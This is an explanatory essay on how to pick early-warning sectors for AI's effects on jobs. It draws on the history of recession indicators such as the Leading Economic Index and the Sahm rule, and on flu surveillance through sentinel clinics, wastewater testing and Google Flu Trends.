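# Choosing leading-indicator sectors for tracking AI's disruption of society

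## What a leading indicator has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches some occupations, markets and institutions years before others. Programmers already use it for a large part of their work, while cooks and motorcycle mechanics rarely encounter it. National statistics will eventually record any large effect on jobs and pay, but late. They also average over everybody, so even a collapse in a small occupation barely moves them. Researchers and governments therefore look for leading-indicator sectors, which AI changes early and in ways that give warning of what is coming elsewhere. However, an early sector can also be an unusual one, and its employment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

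The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of recessions. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, the research group that took over the official US indexes in 1995, sorts economic measurements by when they change. Leading indicators tend to change before the thing one wants to predict. New orders, housing permits and share prices, for example, usually fall before a recession. Coincident indicators, such as production and employment, change at the same time, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, change afterwards. The label depends on what is being predicted, so the same kind of measurement can have different labels. Employment is a coincident indicator of recessions, but employment among translators could be a leading indicator of office employment generally.

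Lead time is the interval between the signal and the change it predicts. Shen and Fang (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, found that the intensity of online discussion about language models predicted changes in job postings, net hiring and other measures one to seven months ahead. Seven months is enough time to prepare a retraining scheme, but a one-month lead is shorter than the delay in publishing some official figures.

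### Why the canary worked

Carbon monoxide has no smell, and before miners carried animals underground, they often didn't know it was there until they collapsed. In the 1890s it killed nineteen of a party of thirty men at the Snaefell mine. Those who explored the mine afterwards used a test devised by the physiologist John Scott Haldane. *Progress in State Medicine* explained at the time that the test worked because a mouse reacts to the gas much more quickly than a man. Rats took twice as long as mice. The Bureau of Mines' *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916) reported experiments in which canaries were more sensitive than mice, sparrows or pigeons, and added that a bird taken quickly into good air recovered and was as sensitive as before. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the birds showed symptoms long before the gas became critical for the workers, which gave the men time to get out.

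The canary breathed the same gas as the miners and reacted sooner. It would have been useless in another shaft, or if it had been as resistant to the gas as a man. Epidemiologists call such an animal a sentinel. They also use the word for a clinic or a small group of people they monitor because they expect a change to appear there first. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease*, a systematic review, similarly states that a sentinel could allow earlier detection if it is more exposed or more susceptible than the target population.

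The Bureau of Mines could also test how reliable canaries were by exposing many of them to gas and observing what happened each time. Sector indicators can't be tested this way, because nobody can repeatedly expose a labour market to AI to see whether translators are always affected first.

### Fixing the target

Whether freelance translation is a good leading indicator depends on what it is supposed to warn of. The same is true of animals used as sentinels for disease. *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents*, a review of the evidence, found some support for sheep as an early warning of an anthrax attack, but found that they give no early warning of Q fever, another infection that people can catch from livestock.

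Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that any prediction about AI and work has to specify the outcome, the level of aggregation and the time horizon. Researchers have chosen different outcomes. Anthropic prioritized unemployment in a March 2026 study because unemployed people want a job and have not found one. Others track the mix of occupations, employment by age, or job advertisements. An indicator can predict one of these well and another badly. If advertisements for one role fall sharply while a related role expands, a forecast of advertisements for the first role may be right while a forecast of unemployment based on it is wrong.

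A forecaster also has to specify how large a change to look for. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that people have used "transformative" both for AI's effects on how companies run and for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The target here, broad disruption, lies between those. It means a large change in employment, pay or institutional practice across many sectors at once, not only where AI arrived first. A collapse in commissions for illustrators would be a disaster for them, but by this definition it is at most a signal. One of Anthropic's scenarios, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3% to 6%, would count. The exact threshold below that is partly a matter of choice, but a forecaster has to choose it, and a horizon, before looking at the data.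 Otherwise, almost any later event will seem to confirm the alarm.

### Five tests

With that target, a sector is useful as an early signal to the extent that:

1. AI reaches the sector early.
2. The sector adjusts fast once people there use AI.
3. Data on the sector arrive quickly.
4. Observers can attribute the change to AI.
5. The sector's experience carries over to others.

No sector is likely to pass all five tests. The Conference Board applies six tests to recession indicators, including consistent timing, economic logic and prompt publication, and concludes that no single series fully qualifies. The tests for AI also conflict with each other, so a sector that does well on some will tend to do badly on others.

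Choosing an indicator may mean trading breadth for speed. In November 2023, the FRED Blog (2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared job postings on the website Indeed with the official US count of job openings. The two series followed each other closely, but the Indeed figures extended to November while the official ones stopped in September. Indeed's data thus gave about two months' warning of the official number because it was available sooner. The official survey, however, aims to cover the entire economy and also reports layoffs and quits. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab makes a similar trade-off in its payroll study of young workers, which is quick and detailed but not necessarily representative.

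Speed also conflicts with attribution, because it takes time to rule out confounders, which are other causes, such as higher interest rates, that move the indicator at the same time as AI. The usual defence is a comparison series, which is the same measurement for a similar group that AI affects less, but a good one takes time to build. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Each firm's schedule for reviewing its GitHub contract was set before Copilot existed, and firms were more likely to adopt Copilot after a review. Comparing firms with early and late reviews therefore separates Copilot's effect from the general slump in technology hiring. Economic contraction specific to technical occupations explained at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022, so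 attributing the whole fall to AI would have been a large error. The data end in June 2025, but the paper is dated November 2026, so this more reliable estimate came about sixteen months after the period it covers.

The requirements that conflict most are that a sector react early and that its experience carry over to other sectors. AI comes first to work where the material is text or code, the result is easy to check, and a buyer can switch without reorganising anything. Most work is not like that. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from business customers. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and produce 0.7% of conversations. A sector that is unusually easy to automate will react first, but it will also be the least representative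 of the rest. A freelance copywriter's work, for example, differs from a hospital administrator's in most of the things that decide whether AI can take it over. It may well be better to give up some lead time and watch a more ordinary sector.

### Exposure and usage

Applying the test of early arrival requires knowing where AI is, and two different kinds of measure have similar names. AI exposure estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, while observed usage records what people and firms actually do with AI.

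The best-known exposure score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, rates each task in an occupation. A task gets 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could by itself at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) stresses that an occupation's score does not record whether workers complete tasks with AI. Anthropic's study estimated that 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations were exposed in theory, but that Claude covered 33% in practice at the time. Authorising drug refills, for example, scores 1 but never appeared in Claude's records. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists limited access, integration costs and low demand as reasons why people may not use AI for a suitable task, and Anthropic adds legal constraints and the need for a person to check the result.

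Exposure still helps predict where people will use AI. Of the tasks Anthropic observed, 97% were ones the Eloundou score counts as feasible. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to standard lists of work activities, then scored each occupation by the activities the AI had successfully helped with. These scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the earlier predictions. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that exposure strongly predicts which workers use AI, though some workers in even the least exposed jobs used it.

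Usage records are also biased, because they describe a platform's customers rather than the workforce. When Yin and Ogut replaced Claude's consumer records with its business records and changed nothing else in their analysis, the estimated effect on employment changed sign. The records are also weak on displacement, which a warning system needs to detect, because workers whom AI has replaced no longer ask it for help. Some published scores mix the two kinds of number, so they can't serve as independent evidence of adoption, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes. Usage is the better evidence that a sector has started using AI, but it is poor evidence of how many jobs are at stake.

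### The order in which change might appear

Once AI arrives, a plausible sequence is that tasks and prices change first, then job postings, hiring, headcount (the number of people employed), and finally national totals, because firms start with what is cheap and easy to reverse. *Weekly Hours, Overtime, and Employment of Manufacturing Production Workers* (Tito, 2019) describes the same behaviour in factories over the business cycle: changing the number of staff is costly, so firms typically alter hours first, and average weekly hours have been on the list of leading indicators since 1938.

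Raymond and Dillon's results fit the middle of the sequence. Firms that adopted Copilot because of a scheduled review cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% within a year, and their technical postings also fell, but adoption had no effect on departures or total technical headcount. Even a large drop in hiring takes years to show in headcount, because each quarter's hires are a small share of the workforce. These firms averaged 8,000 employees, and their hiring fell from roughly 55 technical workers a quarter to about 39, so the missing hires came to less than 0.2% of the workforce per quarter.

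This order is a hypothesis, and it may not hold everywhere. Raymond and Dillon themselves cite earlier research in which robots in Germany mostly shut out young entrants, while automation in the Netherlands displaced people already in their jobs. Postings are also a noisy measure because, as Work Shift points out, some firms advertise jobs that do not exist to collect résumés, and others hire without advertising. Counting postings also misses changes in the jobs themselves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that US employers were redesigning tasks within jobs as well as shifting where they hire.

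A signal that follows the sequence accurately can still overstate the net loss of jobs, possibly for years. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that payroll statistics record losses in established work promptly but new work late, because much of the new work comes from firms that first have to develop a product and find customers. In the computing era, US firms that had entered in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll employment by 1998, and nobody could have predicted that from established firms' employment figures in 1980.

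### How often an alarm is right

An indicator that has preceded every past disruption may also have signaled many times when no disruption followed. Three measures are needed to describe its record. Sensitivity is the share of real changes that the indicator detects. The false-positive rate is the share of periods without a real change in which it signals anyway. Positive predictive value is the share of its signals that are followed by a real change, which is what someone looking at a signal wants to know.

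Suppose an indicator tracks 20 sectors for ten quarters, and disruption begins in 10 of the 200 sector-quarters. The indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real onset | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No onset | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Of the 27 alarms, 8 are right, or about 30%. The share is this low even though the indicator gives a false alarm in only a tenth of the quiet quarters, because there are 190 quiet quarters. A tenth of them is 19, which is more than the number of real onsets.

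In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of periods with a real onset, the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In the example, raising sensitivity to 100% lifts this value only to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to about 46%. The frequency of real onsets matters even more. With 40 onsets instead of 10, two out of three of the same indicator's alarms would be correct. An indicator that looked excellent in a turbulent period can therefore mislead in a calm one, even if its sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same.

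These figures are invented because nobody has a record of AI disruption that covers 200 sector-quarters and includes ten agreed onsets. Recession forecasters, by contrast, can check decades of past alarms against what happened next.

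## Recession forecasting: the US Leading Economic Index

The US record begins in 1938. During a sharp recession that year, a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research institute, which statistics would show that a recovery was coming. *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (Mitchell and Burns, 1938) examined 487 monthly and quarterly series and selected the 71 whose timing had been most consistent.

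They also described an ideal indicator. It would cover at least half a century, always turn three months, or preferably six, before the economy, and move smoothly, with large swings. It would also be tied to general business closely enough that it could be expected to keep working. No series had all these properties. Pig iron production covered fifteen business cycles and turned up three months before the economy on average, but its timing ranged from thirteen months before to one month after. Factory employment was much more regular, never more than two months early or one month late, but its average lead was zero.

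Some movements in the series had nothing to do with the business cycle. Building permits rose sharply in the spring of 1929 because builders in New York City were rushing to file plans before a new law limited the height of apartment houses. Outside New York, permits had fallen considerably. Indicators could also stop working. Railway purchases would have belonged on such a list thirty or forty years earlier, but by 1938 they no longer rose ahead of recoveries.

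Anyone who screens hundreds of series will also find some that led by luck. Several of the 1938 series covered only five recoveries. If an irrelevant series has an even chance of turning up before any given recovery, it has a 1 in 32 chance of leading all five, so about 15 out of 487 such series would have a perfect record. Over the sixteen recoveries that pig iron covered, the chance is 1 in 65,536. Mitchell and Burns were aware of this danger. They expected that someone could build an index that had turned up before every recent recovery, but thought it would deserve much confidence only after it had also worked over several future cycles.

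### Scoring the candidates

Three decades later, Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, turned these standards into numbers. They gave each of 122 series up to 100 points on each of six criteria, then averaged the six scores:

- Economic significance: the series has an understood and important role in the business cycle.
- Statistical adequacy: it measures what it is supposed to measure, and will continue to.
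- Conformity: it has risen and fallen with past cycles.
- Timing: its leads or lags have been consistent.
- Smoothness: a change of direction usually means something.
- Currency: new figures appear promptly.

Moore and Shiskin considered economic significance essential, because a series with a good record may not repeat it if nothing explains why it worked. It was also the hardest criterion to score. They tried and rejected several ways of scoring it, and admitted that a scoring system may only move the analyst's judgment to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see. A series with zero for economic significance could still average 83 out of 100 if it had full marks on the other five criteria, so they didn't simply select the series with the highest scores. The scores were useful mainly because other researchers could see each judgment and dispute it.

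Moore and Shiskin give an example of how a short record can mislead. The unemployment rate of married men had risen an average of 15 months before business cycle peaks, but the series began in 1954 and covered only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The total unemployment rate, which goes back much further, suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months. From this comparison, they concluded that the tendency to lead was real but the length of the lead was not.

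### How the index combines them

The Leading Economic Index (LEI), which the Conference Board now publishes every month, descends from this work. The Conference Board (2026) lists ten components and states that the index leads turning points by around seven months. There is a plausible reason for each component to move early:

| Component | Why it should move early |
|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | Firms cut hours before they cut staff |
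| New claims for unemployment insurance | Layoffs appear here within days |
| New orders for consumer goods and materials | Factories receive orders before they produce |
| Purchasing managers' index of new orders | Managers report a change in demand almost at once |
| New orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft | Firms buy equipment when they expect to grow |
| Building permits for new private housing | Builders need a permit before they start work |
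| Share prices (S&P 500) | Investors trade on the profits they expect |
| Leading Credit Index | Tighter credit comes before lower spending |
| Ten-year Treasury yield minus the Federal Reserve's short-term rate | The gap shrinks when monetary policy is tight |
| Consumer expectations for business conditions | Worried households postpone large purchases |

Share prices can easily move several percent in a month, while the factory working week rarely changes by even one percent. If the Conference Board simply averaged the changes, the index would mostly follow the stock market. It therefore divides each component's monthly change by that component's usual volatility. If *s*ᵢ is the standard deviation of component *i*'s monthly changes, its weight is

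*w*ᵢ = (1/*s*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*s*ⱼ).

The index gives more volatile components less weight, so that a typical move in any component has the same effect. For example, if an index had only two components, hours with a standard deviation of 0.5% and share prices with a standard deviation of 4%, their weights would be 8/9 and 1/9, and a typical move in either would change the index by 0.44%. The Conference Board recalculates the weights every year, according to a notice reproduced in Fed Prime Rate's *Conference Board LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX NOVEMBER 2025*. The weights do not depend on how well a component has predicted recessions. This prevents the Conference Board from tuning them to fit the past, but a poor predictor can count as much as a good one.

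A single monthly fall means little, so the Conference Board looks at the depth, diffusion and duration of a decline. Its rule signals a recession when, over the same six months, the LEI falls at an annual rate of more than about 4% and no more than half of its components rise. The second condition uses a diffusion index, which counts the direction of each component's change but not its size. The LEI can therefore fall while most of its components rise, as happened between November 2025 and May 2026, when it fell by 0.3% but its diffusion index stood at 70.

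### The 1990 recession and the problem of revised data

In 1989 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson introduced a more sophisticated index. It used seven variables, several of them interest rates, to estimate the probability that the US would be in recession six months later. The first recession after its publication began in July 1990. In a 1993 review, Stock and Watson found that their model had been roughly right in forecasting a mild decline that summer but had missed the steep falls of October and November. They concluded that one important cause was the weight the model gave to financial variables. Earlier recessions had tended to follow tight monetary policy, which shows up clearly in interest rates. Policy was not especially tight in 1990, and an index that closely fits several past recessions can still miss one with a different cause.

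Around the same time, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch asked whether the official composite index had ever predicted the economy as well as its history suggested. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and the index's compilers had also changed its components, partly in response to earlier disappointing results. A researcher who tests today's version against past recessions is therefore using data that no forecaster had at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch instead reconstructed the data a forecaster would have had each month, forecast industrial production with and without the index, and compared the errors. The index performed well in its revised form but did not improve forecasts made with the data available at the time, according to a summary by McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004).

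Revisions are still large enough to matter. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the latest annual revision lowered US industrial production, relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. Third-quarter growth in gross domestic product (GDP) rose by 0.9 points on an annual basis between two estimates. The Conference Board also recomputes the LEI's entire history every year and warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

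Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the index's ten components did help to forecast industrial production in real time, although a different way of combining them did slightly better. The published version, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), reports significant predictive ability one to six months ahead from 1989 to 2009. It also criticizes earlier tests for hiding the index's value by pairing the index as first published with revised production figures, which forecasters never had at the time. But when Heij and colleagues forecast the Conference Board's index of current conditions instead, simple models that used only the current-conditions index's own past values were not significantly less accurate.

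### The recession that did not come

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and the best-known recession indicators began to point to a recession. The LEI started falling that spring and kept falling for almost two years. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Index of Leading Economic Indicators Continues to Decline in October* reported another warning sign, a steady fall in the ratio of the coincident index to the lagging one. When the Conference Board published *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* (2023) more than a year later, the recession had still not arrived. The Conference Board had first expected it around the end of 2022, then during 2023, then around the turn of 2024, and dropped the forecast in February 2024. GDP grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

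The yield curve, which compares interest rates on government debt of different maturities, gave a false recession signal for just as long. Long-term rates are usually higher, but the curve inverts when short-term rates rise above them, usually because the central bank has tightened policy and investors expect it to cut rates later. All eight US recessions from 1969 to 2020 followed an inversion. In October 2022 the yield on three-month Treasury bills rose above that on ten-year bonds, and it stayed there until December 2024. In spring 2023 a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model based on this gap estimated about a 70% probability of a recession a year later.

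An indicator that is right only three times in four would still get eight out of eight about 10% of the time, so the curve's record is not overwhelming evidence. The count also overstates the curve's success. It includes the 2020 recession, which followed an inversion in 2019 but was caused by a pandemic, and it omits 1966, when the curve inverted and the economy slowed without a recession. The later failure may have happened because investors expected rate cuts in response to falling inflation rather than a slump. If so, the inversion correctly predicted lower interest rates, and the error was in reading it as a sign of recession.

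The LEI and the yield curve were also not fully independent, because an interest rate gap is one of the LEI's ten components. Anyone who cited both counted some of the same evidence twice. Another four components cover manufacturing, which employs fewer than one in ten American workers. After the pandemic, households shifted their spending from goods back to services, which depressed manufacturing orders while the rest of the economy grew.

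### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a simpler indicator in 2019. The Sahm rule triggers when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous year. Sahm meant it to detect recessions that had already begun, not to forecast them, so that the government could quickly and automatically start sending people money. The rule would have triggered early in every US recession since 1970.

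In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, against a low of 3.6%, so the rule triggered by a margin of 0.03 points. The report came out on August 2, and Sahm said she did not think the US was in a recession. She said the rule was probably exaggerating the weakness because immigration had greatly increased the number of people looking for work. Unemployment usually rises because people lose their jobs, but it can also rise because people arrive faster than employers hire them.

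Suppose a town has 1,000 people in its labour force, 36 of whom are unemployed. If six newcomers start looking for work and don't find it right away, unemployment rises from 3.6% to about 4.2%. That is enough to trigger the rule if it lasts, although nobody has lost a job. Layoffs distinguish this case from one in which people are losing their jobs. In 2024 layoffs stayed low, and no recession followed.

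Sahm's explanation is more credible than most reasons people give for why their own indicator doesn't count this time, because she gave it immediately, before anyone knew the outcome, and others could check it against separate data. The exact threshold had been public for five years, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether the rule had triggered. By contrast, forecasters who had only warned in 2022 that a recession was "coming" could keep postponing it.

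### The case for combining

Defenders of composite indexes can accept most of this and still prefer them to single series. The Conference Board argues that an index reveals turning points more clearly and convincingly than any one component does. Mitchell and Burns had likewise thought it unsafe to rely on one series or a few, because every series has errors and many of these cancel out when a wide range of series is combined. Someone who watched only layoffs in 2023 would have been right, but nobody could have known in advance that layoffs were the series to trust.

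How much combining helps depends on how similar the errors are. If *n* indicators each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If ten indicators have unrelated errors, their average has about 32% of the error of a single indicator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and even a thousand indicators would only reduce it to 71%. Mitchell and Burns saw a large proportion of the most trustworthy indicators turn up together in the autumn of 1932, then fall back during the winter as the Depression reached a second low in March 1933. The indicators agreed because they were all responding to the same brief recovery. A recession could similarly make translation, illustration and freelance writing decline together, and it would be a mistake to count them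 as three confirmations of AI disruption.

### The index in late 2026

The LEI has since given another false alarm. It fell by 2.8% in the first half of 2025, an annual rate of about 5.5%, and then by 1.2% in the second half. RISMedia (2026) reported in February that the six-month growth rate had not crossed the recession threshold since August 2025. CME Group noted that the index still pointed to a slowdown although GDP had grown at a 4.4% rate in the third quarter of 2025.

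The index is close to flat in the latest figures. BFM Bourse's *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* reports a small decline in October 2026 after no change in September. *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble* (Mark, 2026) puts the October decline at 0.3% and attributes it mostly to weak building permits. It also reports that the index rose 0.1% over six months and fell 0.5% over the year, which is far from the threshold. GDP grew at a rate of about 4.2% in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser.

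A healthy LEI is little indication of whether AI is disrupting work, and AI may even be raising the index. The LEI rose in May 2026 mainly because of share prices and the interest rate gap, and the Conference Board credited heavy business spending on AI and data centres with helping to keep the economy growing. Econbrowser also notes a persistent gap between strong output growth and weaker labour market indicators, though this could have many causes. In a recession, output and employment fall together, whereas AI could reduce employment in many occupations while output rises. An index for AI disruption would therefore need different components.

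### Designing indicators without past cycles

People tracking AI's disruption can easily adopt some of the recession forecasters' practices. Anyone who proposes a sector as an early signal can state why it should change before others and what else should change if that reason is correct. For example, layoffs should have risen in 2024 if the Sahm rule had been right about a recession. They can also publish in advance the threshold, the horizon, and which result would count as a false alarm.

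Testing on unrevised data takes more preparation, because someone has to save each release as it first appears. A job site or payroll company may later change its sample or reclassify occupations. Records of AI use also have to be saved, since their coverage changes whenever a company launches a new product. Otherwise, a researcher in 2030 could find a clear warning in the revised data for 2026 that wasn't visible in the data available at the time.

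AI disruption has no past cycles, so there is no long record to use. Even after the first broad disruption, the evidence will be thin. Under the earlier assumption about luck, half of all irrelevant series will have turned before that disruption, and each will have a perfect record based on a single event.

Recession researchers have dealt with short records partly by looking abroad. In *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting*, Klein and Moore tested indicators mainly on data that had not been used to choose them, from the US and nine other countries. This would help less with AI, because companies release the same models in many countries at almost the same time, so the countries' experiences are not separate trials. Moore and Shiskin's approach to married men's unemployment may be more useful. They judged that series, which had two observations, by a related series with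 many. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the longer series is the record of earlier technologies that people expected to eliminate particular occupations. That record can show whether early signs in one occupation spread to others, but not how many months of warning AI will give.

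## Disease surveillance: sentinel clinics and Google Flu Trends

Recession forecasters can test their warnings against a real recession about once a decade. Influenza returns every winter, so epidemiologists have had many more chances to learn which early signals work. They also have to estimate cases in the whole population from a small part of it, because most people with flu never take a test.

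The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relies partly on sentinel clinics to track flu. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes a network of about 4,000 healthcare providers that report every week how many patients they saw and how many had influenza-like illness, defined as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or a sore throat. The network covered more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season. France was the first country to computerize its surveillance, in 1984, according to Nature's *When Google got flu wrong*.

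### Choosing the sites

Sentinel clinics give early warning of flu because they report cases quickly, and their reports are useful because their patients resemble the wider population. Those patients do not catch flu sooner than anyone else, so the clinics differ from canaries, which are affected first. Translators are more like canaries, since AI affected their work early. The nearest equivalent to a network of sentinel clinics would be a panel of ordinary employers who report their hiring every week.

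The most reliable way to get representative sites is to choose them at random. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues) describes how Vermont once tried this by having a health department employee phone a random sample of practices each week to ask for case reports. Sentinel networks more often recruit clinics that are willing to report, then correct the results. CDC, for example, weights each state's figure by the state's population. Suppose a state of ten million people and a state of one million each report 50,000 visits, and influenza-like illness accounts for 2% of visits in the larger state and 6% in the smaller. Pooling the visits gives 4%, but weighting by population gives 2.4%. This weighting does not correct for differences between people who visit the reporting clinics and others in the same area, and CDC warns that its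 data may overrepresent some groups.

The set of clinics that report also changes from week to week. If more children's clinics than usual report, the share of patients with fevers may rise even if fevers are no more common among the public. For its state activity levels, CDC therefore adjusts the expected figure every week to the clinics that actually reported, using each clinic's own history or, for a new clinic, the average for its type. Data from payroll companies and job sites have the same problem. If a payroll company signs up many young software firms, its figures for programmers will change even if no firm has hired or fired anyone. Comparing each firm with its own past avoids most of this error.

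### Setting the alarm

Some people have fevers and coughs all year, so a flu alarm needs a threshold. CDC takes the weeks in the last three seasons when little flu was circulating and calculates the average share of visits for influenza-like illness. The threshold, which CDC calls the baseline, is

mean of the quiet weeks + 2 × their standard deviation.

The national baseline for 2025–26 is 3.1%. For example, a mean of 2.3% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points would give that figure. Regional baselines range from 2.0% in Iowa and its neighbours to 4.5% in the region that includes New York, so a week at 3% would be above the baseline in Iowa but below it in New York. Sectors also need separate thresholds, because a fall that is ordinary in freelance commissions might be unprecedented in hospital hiring.

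If quiet weeks follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them will exceed the threshold by chance. With thirty quiet weeks a year, a single series would produce less than one false alarm a year. Someone who checks 20 sectors every month makes 240 checks a year and should expect five or six false alarms even if nothing is happening. Waiting for a second bad month would eliminate many of these but shorten the lead time by a month.

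CDC uses laboratory tests for the virus to identify quiet weeks. A week counts as quiet if it belongs to a run of at least two weeks that each produced less than 2% of the season's positive samples. No comparable test can identify months when AI had little effect on the labour market. A baseline drawn from the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would include the pandemic's collapse and rebound in hiring, making the standard deviation so large that even a serious fall might not trigger an alarm. Updating the baseline every year, as CDC does, would turn three years of slow decline into the new baseline, because AI does not go away each spring as flu does.

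Laboratories also help identify the cause. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) points out that rates of influenza-like illness do not necessarily track influenza infections, since other viruses cause the same symptoms. The CDC therefore publishes the clinics' figures alongside results from about 400 laboratories. A fall in job vacancies likewise has several possible causes, and even a very precise count would not show which one is responsible.

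### Judging a surveillance system

The CDC guidelines by German and colleagues list nine attributes of a surveillance system. Several are practical, such as simplicity and whether people are willing to take part. The most relevant here are sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness and timeliness.

German and colleagues point out that a surveillance system with low sensitivity can still follow a trend if its sensitivity stays roughly constant. If clinics always detect 10% of cases, their count will double when the true number doubles. But the count will also double if a news story prompts twice as many sick people to see a doctor while the number of cases stays the same. Outbreak investigators often start by checking whether awareness, testing or reporting has changed. Similarly, an incomplete count of layoffs attributed to AI could be useful if employers' willingness to name AI as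 the cause stayed constant. That willingness has almost certainly changed, because AI has become a more familiar explanation for layoffs, and it is sometimes more flattering than weak sales.

Calculating predictive value requires a record of every alarm and what the investigation found. Without one, people remember the successes. CDC has warned that investigating false alarms can be expensive, but more sensitivity is sometimes worth the cost. In 1983 Kentucky spent about $4,300 actively seeking reports of hepatitis A and found nine additional cases. Treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more.

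How quickly a warning must arrive depends on what people can do with it. One system typically took 11 days from the start of symptoms to alert officials to a case of shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. Eleven days would be very fast for a labour market indicator, since retraining takes months, so an AI tracker can wait a few weeks for better evidence.

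### Wastewater and other involuntary signals

Many viruses appear in an infected person's stool, sometimes before the person feels ill and even if they never do. A laboratory can therefore estimate how much virus is circulating in a town by sampling its sewage, even if nobody visits a doctor or takes a test. This was especially useful once people switched to home tests for COVID-19 and official case counts missed a growing share of infections. In 2022 British authorities repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered boosters to all children in the city aged one to nine, although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis.

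Sewage testing does not show who is infected or how ill they are. Rain dilutes the sewage, and a new variant may make people shed more or less virus, so the same measurement can correspond to different numbers of infections.

Payroll records and completed sales have similar advantages because they exist whether or not anyone wants to report a change. Surveys of creators, by contrast, depend on who chooses to answer, and layoff announcements depend on what a company wants investors to believe. Payroll and sales data still have to be interpreted. A payroll record, for example, contains the date a job ended but not the reason.

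### How Google chose its search terms

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu from people's searches. Its estimates took about a day to appear, while the clinics' figures took one to two weeks. The system estimated current flu levels sooner, much as the Indeed job postings were available before the official count, but it did not predict future levels.

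Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how it worked. Let *P* be the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, and *Q* the share of Google searches that use certain flu-related terms. The model was

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ logit(*Q*) + ε,

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and ε is the error. The logit keeps the estimated share between 0 and 100%.

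To choose the search terms, the team tested each of the 50 million most common US searches separately against the CDC's figures for nine regions, which required 450 million models. They ranked the searches by how well each predicted weeks left out of the fitting, then combined the best ones and found that the top 45 worked best together. All 45 were related to flu, including searches about its complications and about cold remedies, although the team had given the system no medical knowledge.

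Nineteen of the 55 searches ranked just below the 45 chosen terms had nothing to do with flu, including "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st. Americans search for both in winter, which is also flu season. The selection method could not distinguish between searches people make because they are ill and searches they make because it is winter. Some of the chosen terms could have had the same weakness without looking unrelated to flu. For example, people search for bronchitis in winter for many reasons.

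Mitchell and Burns had worried that some of the 487 economic series they screened would fit by luck. Google screened 50 million search queries against 128 weeks of data per region, covering only four flu seasons. The team kept 42 later weeks aside for a final test, in which the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those weeks came from another ordinary winter season, so a model that partly detected winter rather than flu would also have passed.

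Ginsberg and colleagues did not present the system as a replacement for clinics. They warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic, and that a drug recall could cause a false alarm.

### Swine flu in 2009

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the flu pandemic that began in spring 2009, the first pandemic after its launch. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared its estimates with data from clinics and hospitals. At the spring peak, influenza-like illness accounted for 2.7% of visits nationally, while Google estimated 1.5%. In New York City's emergency departments it reached 14.3% of visits, while Google's estimate for New York reached 1.4%.

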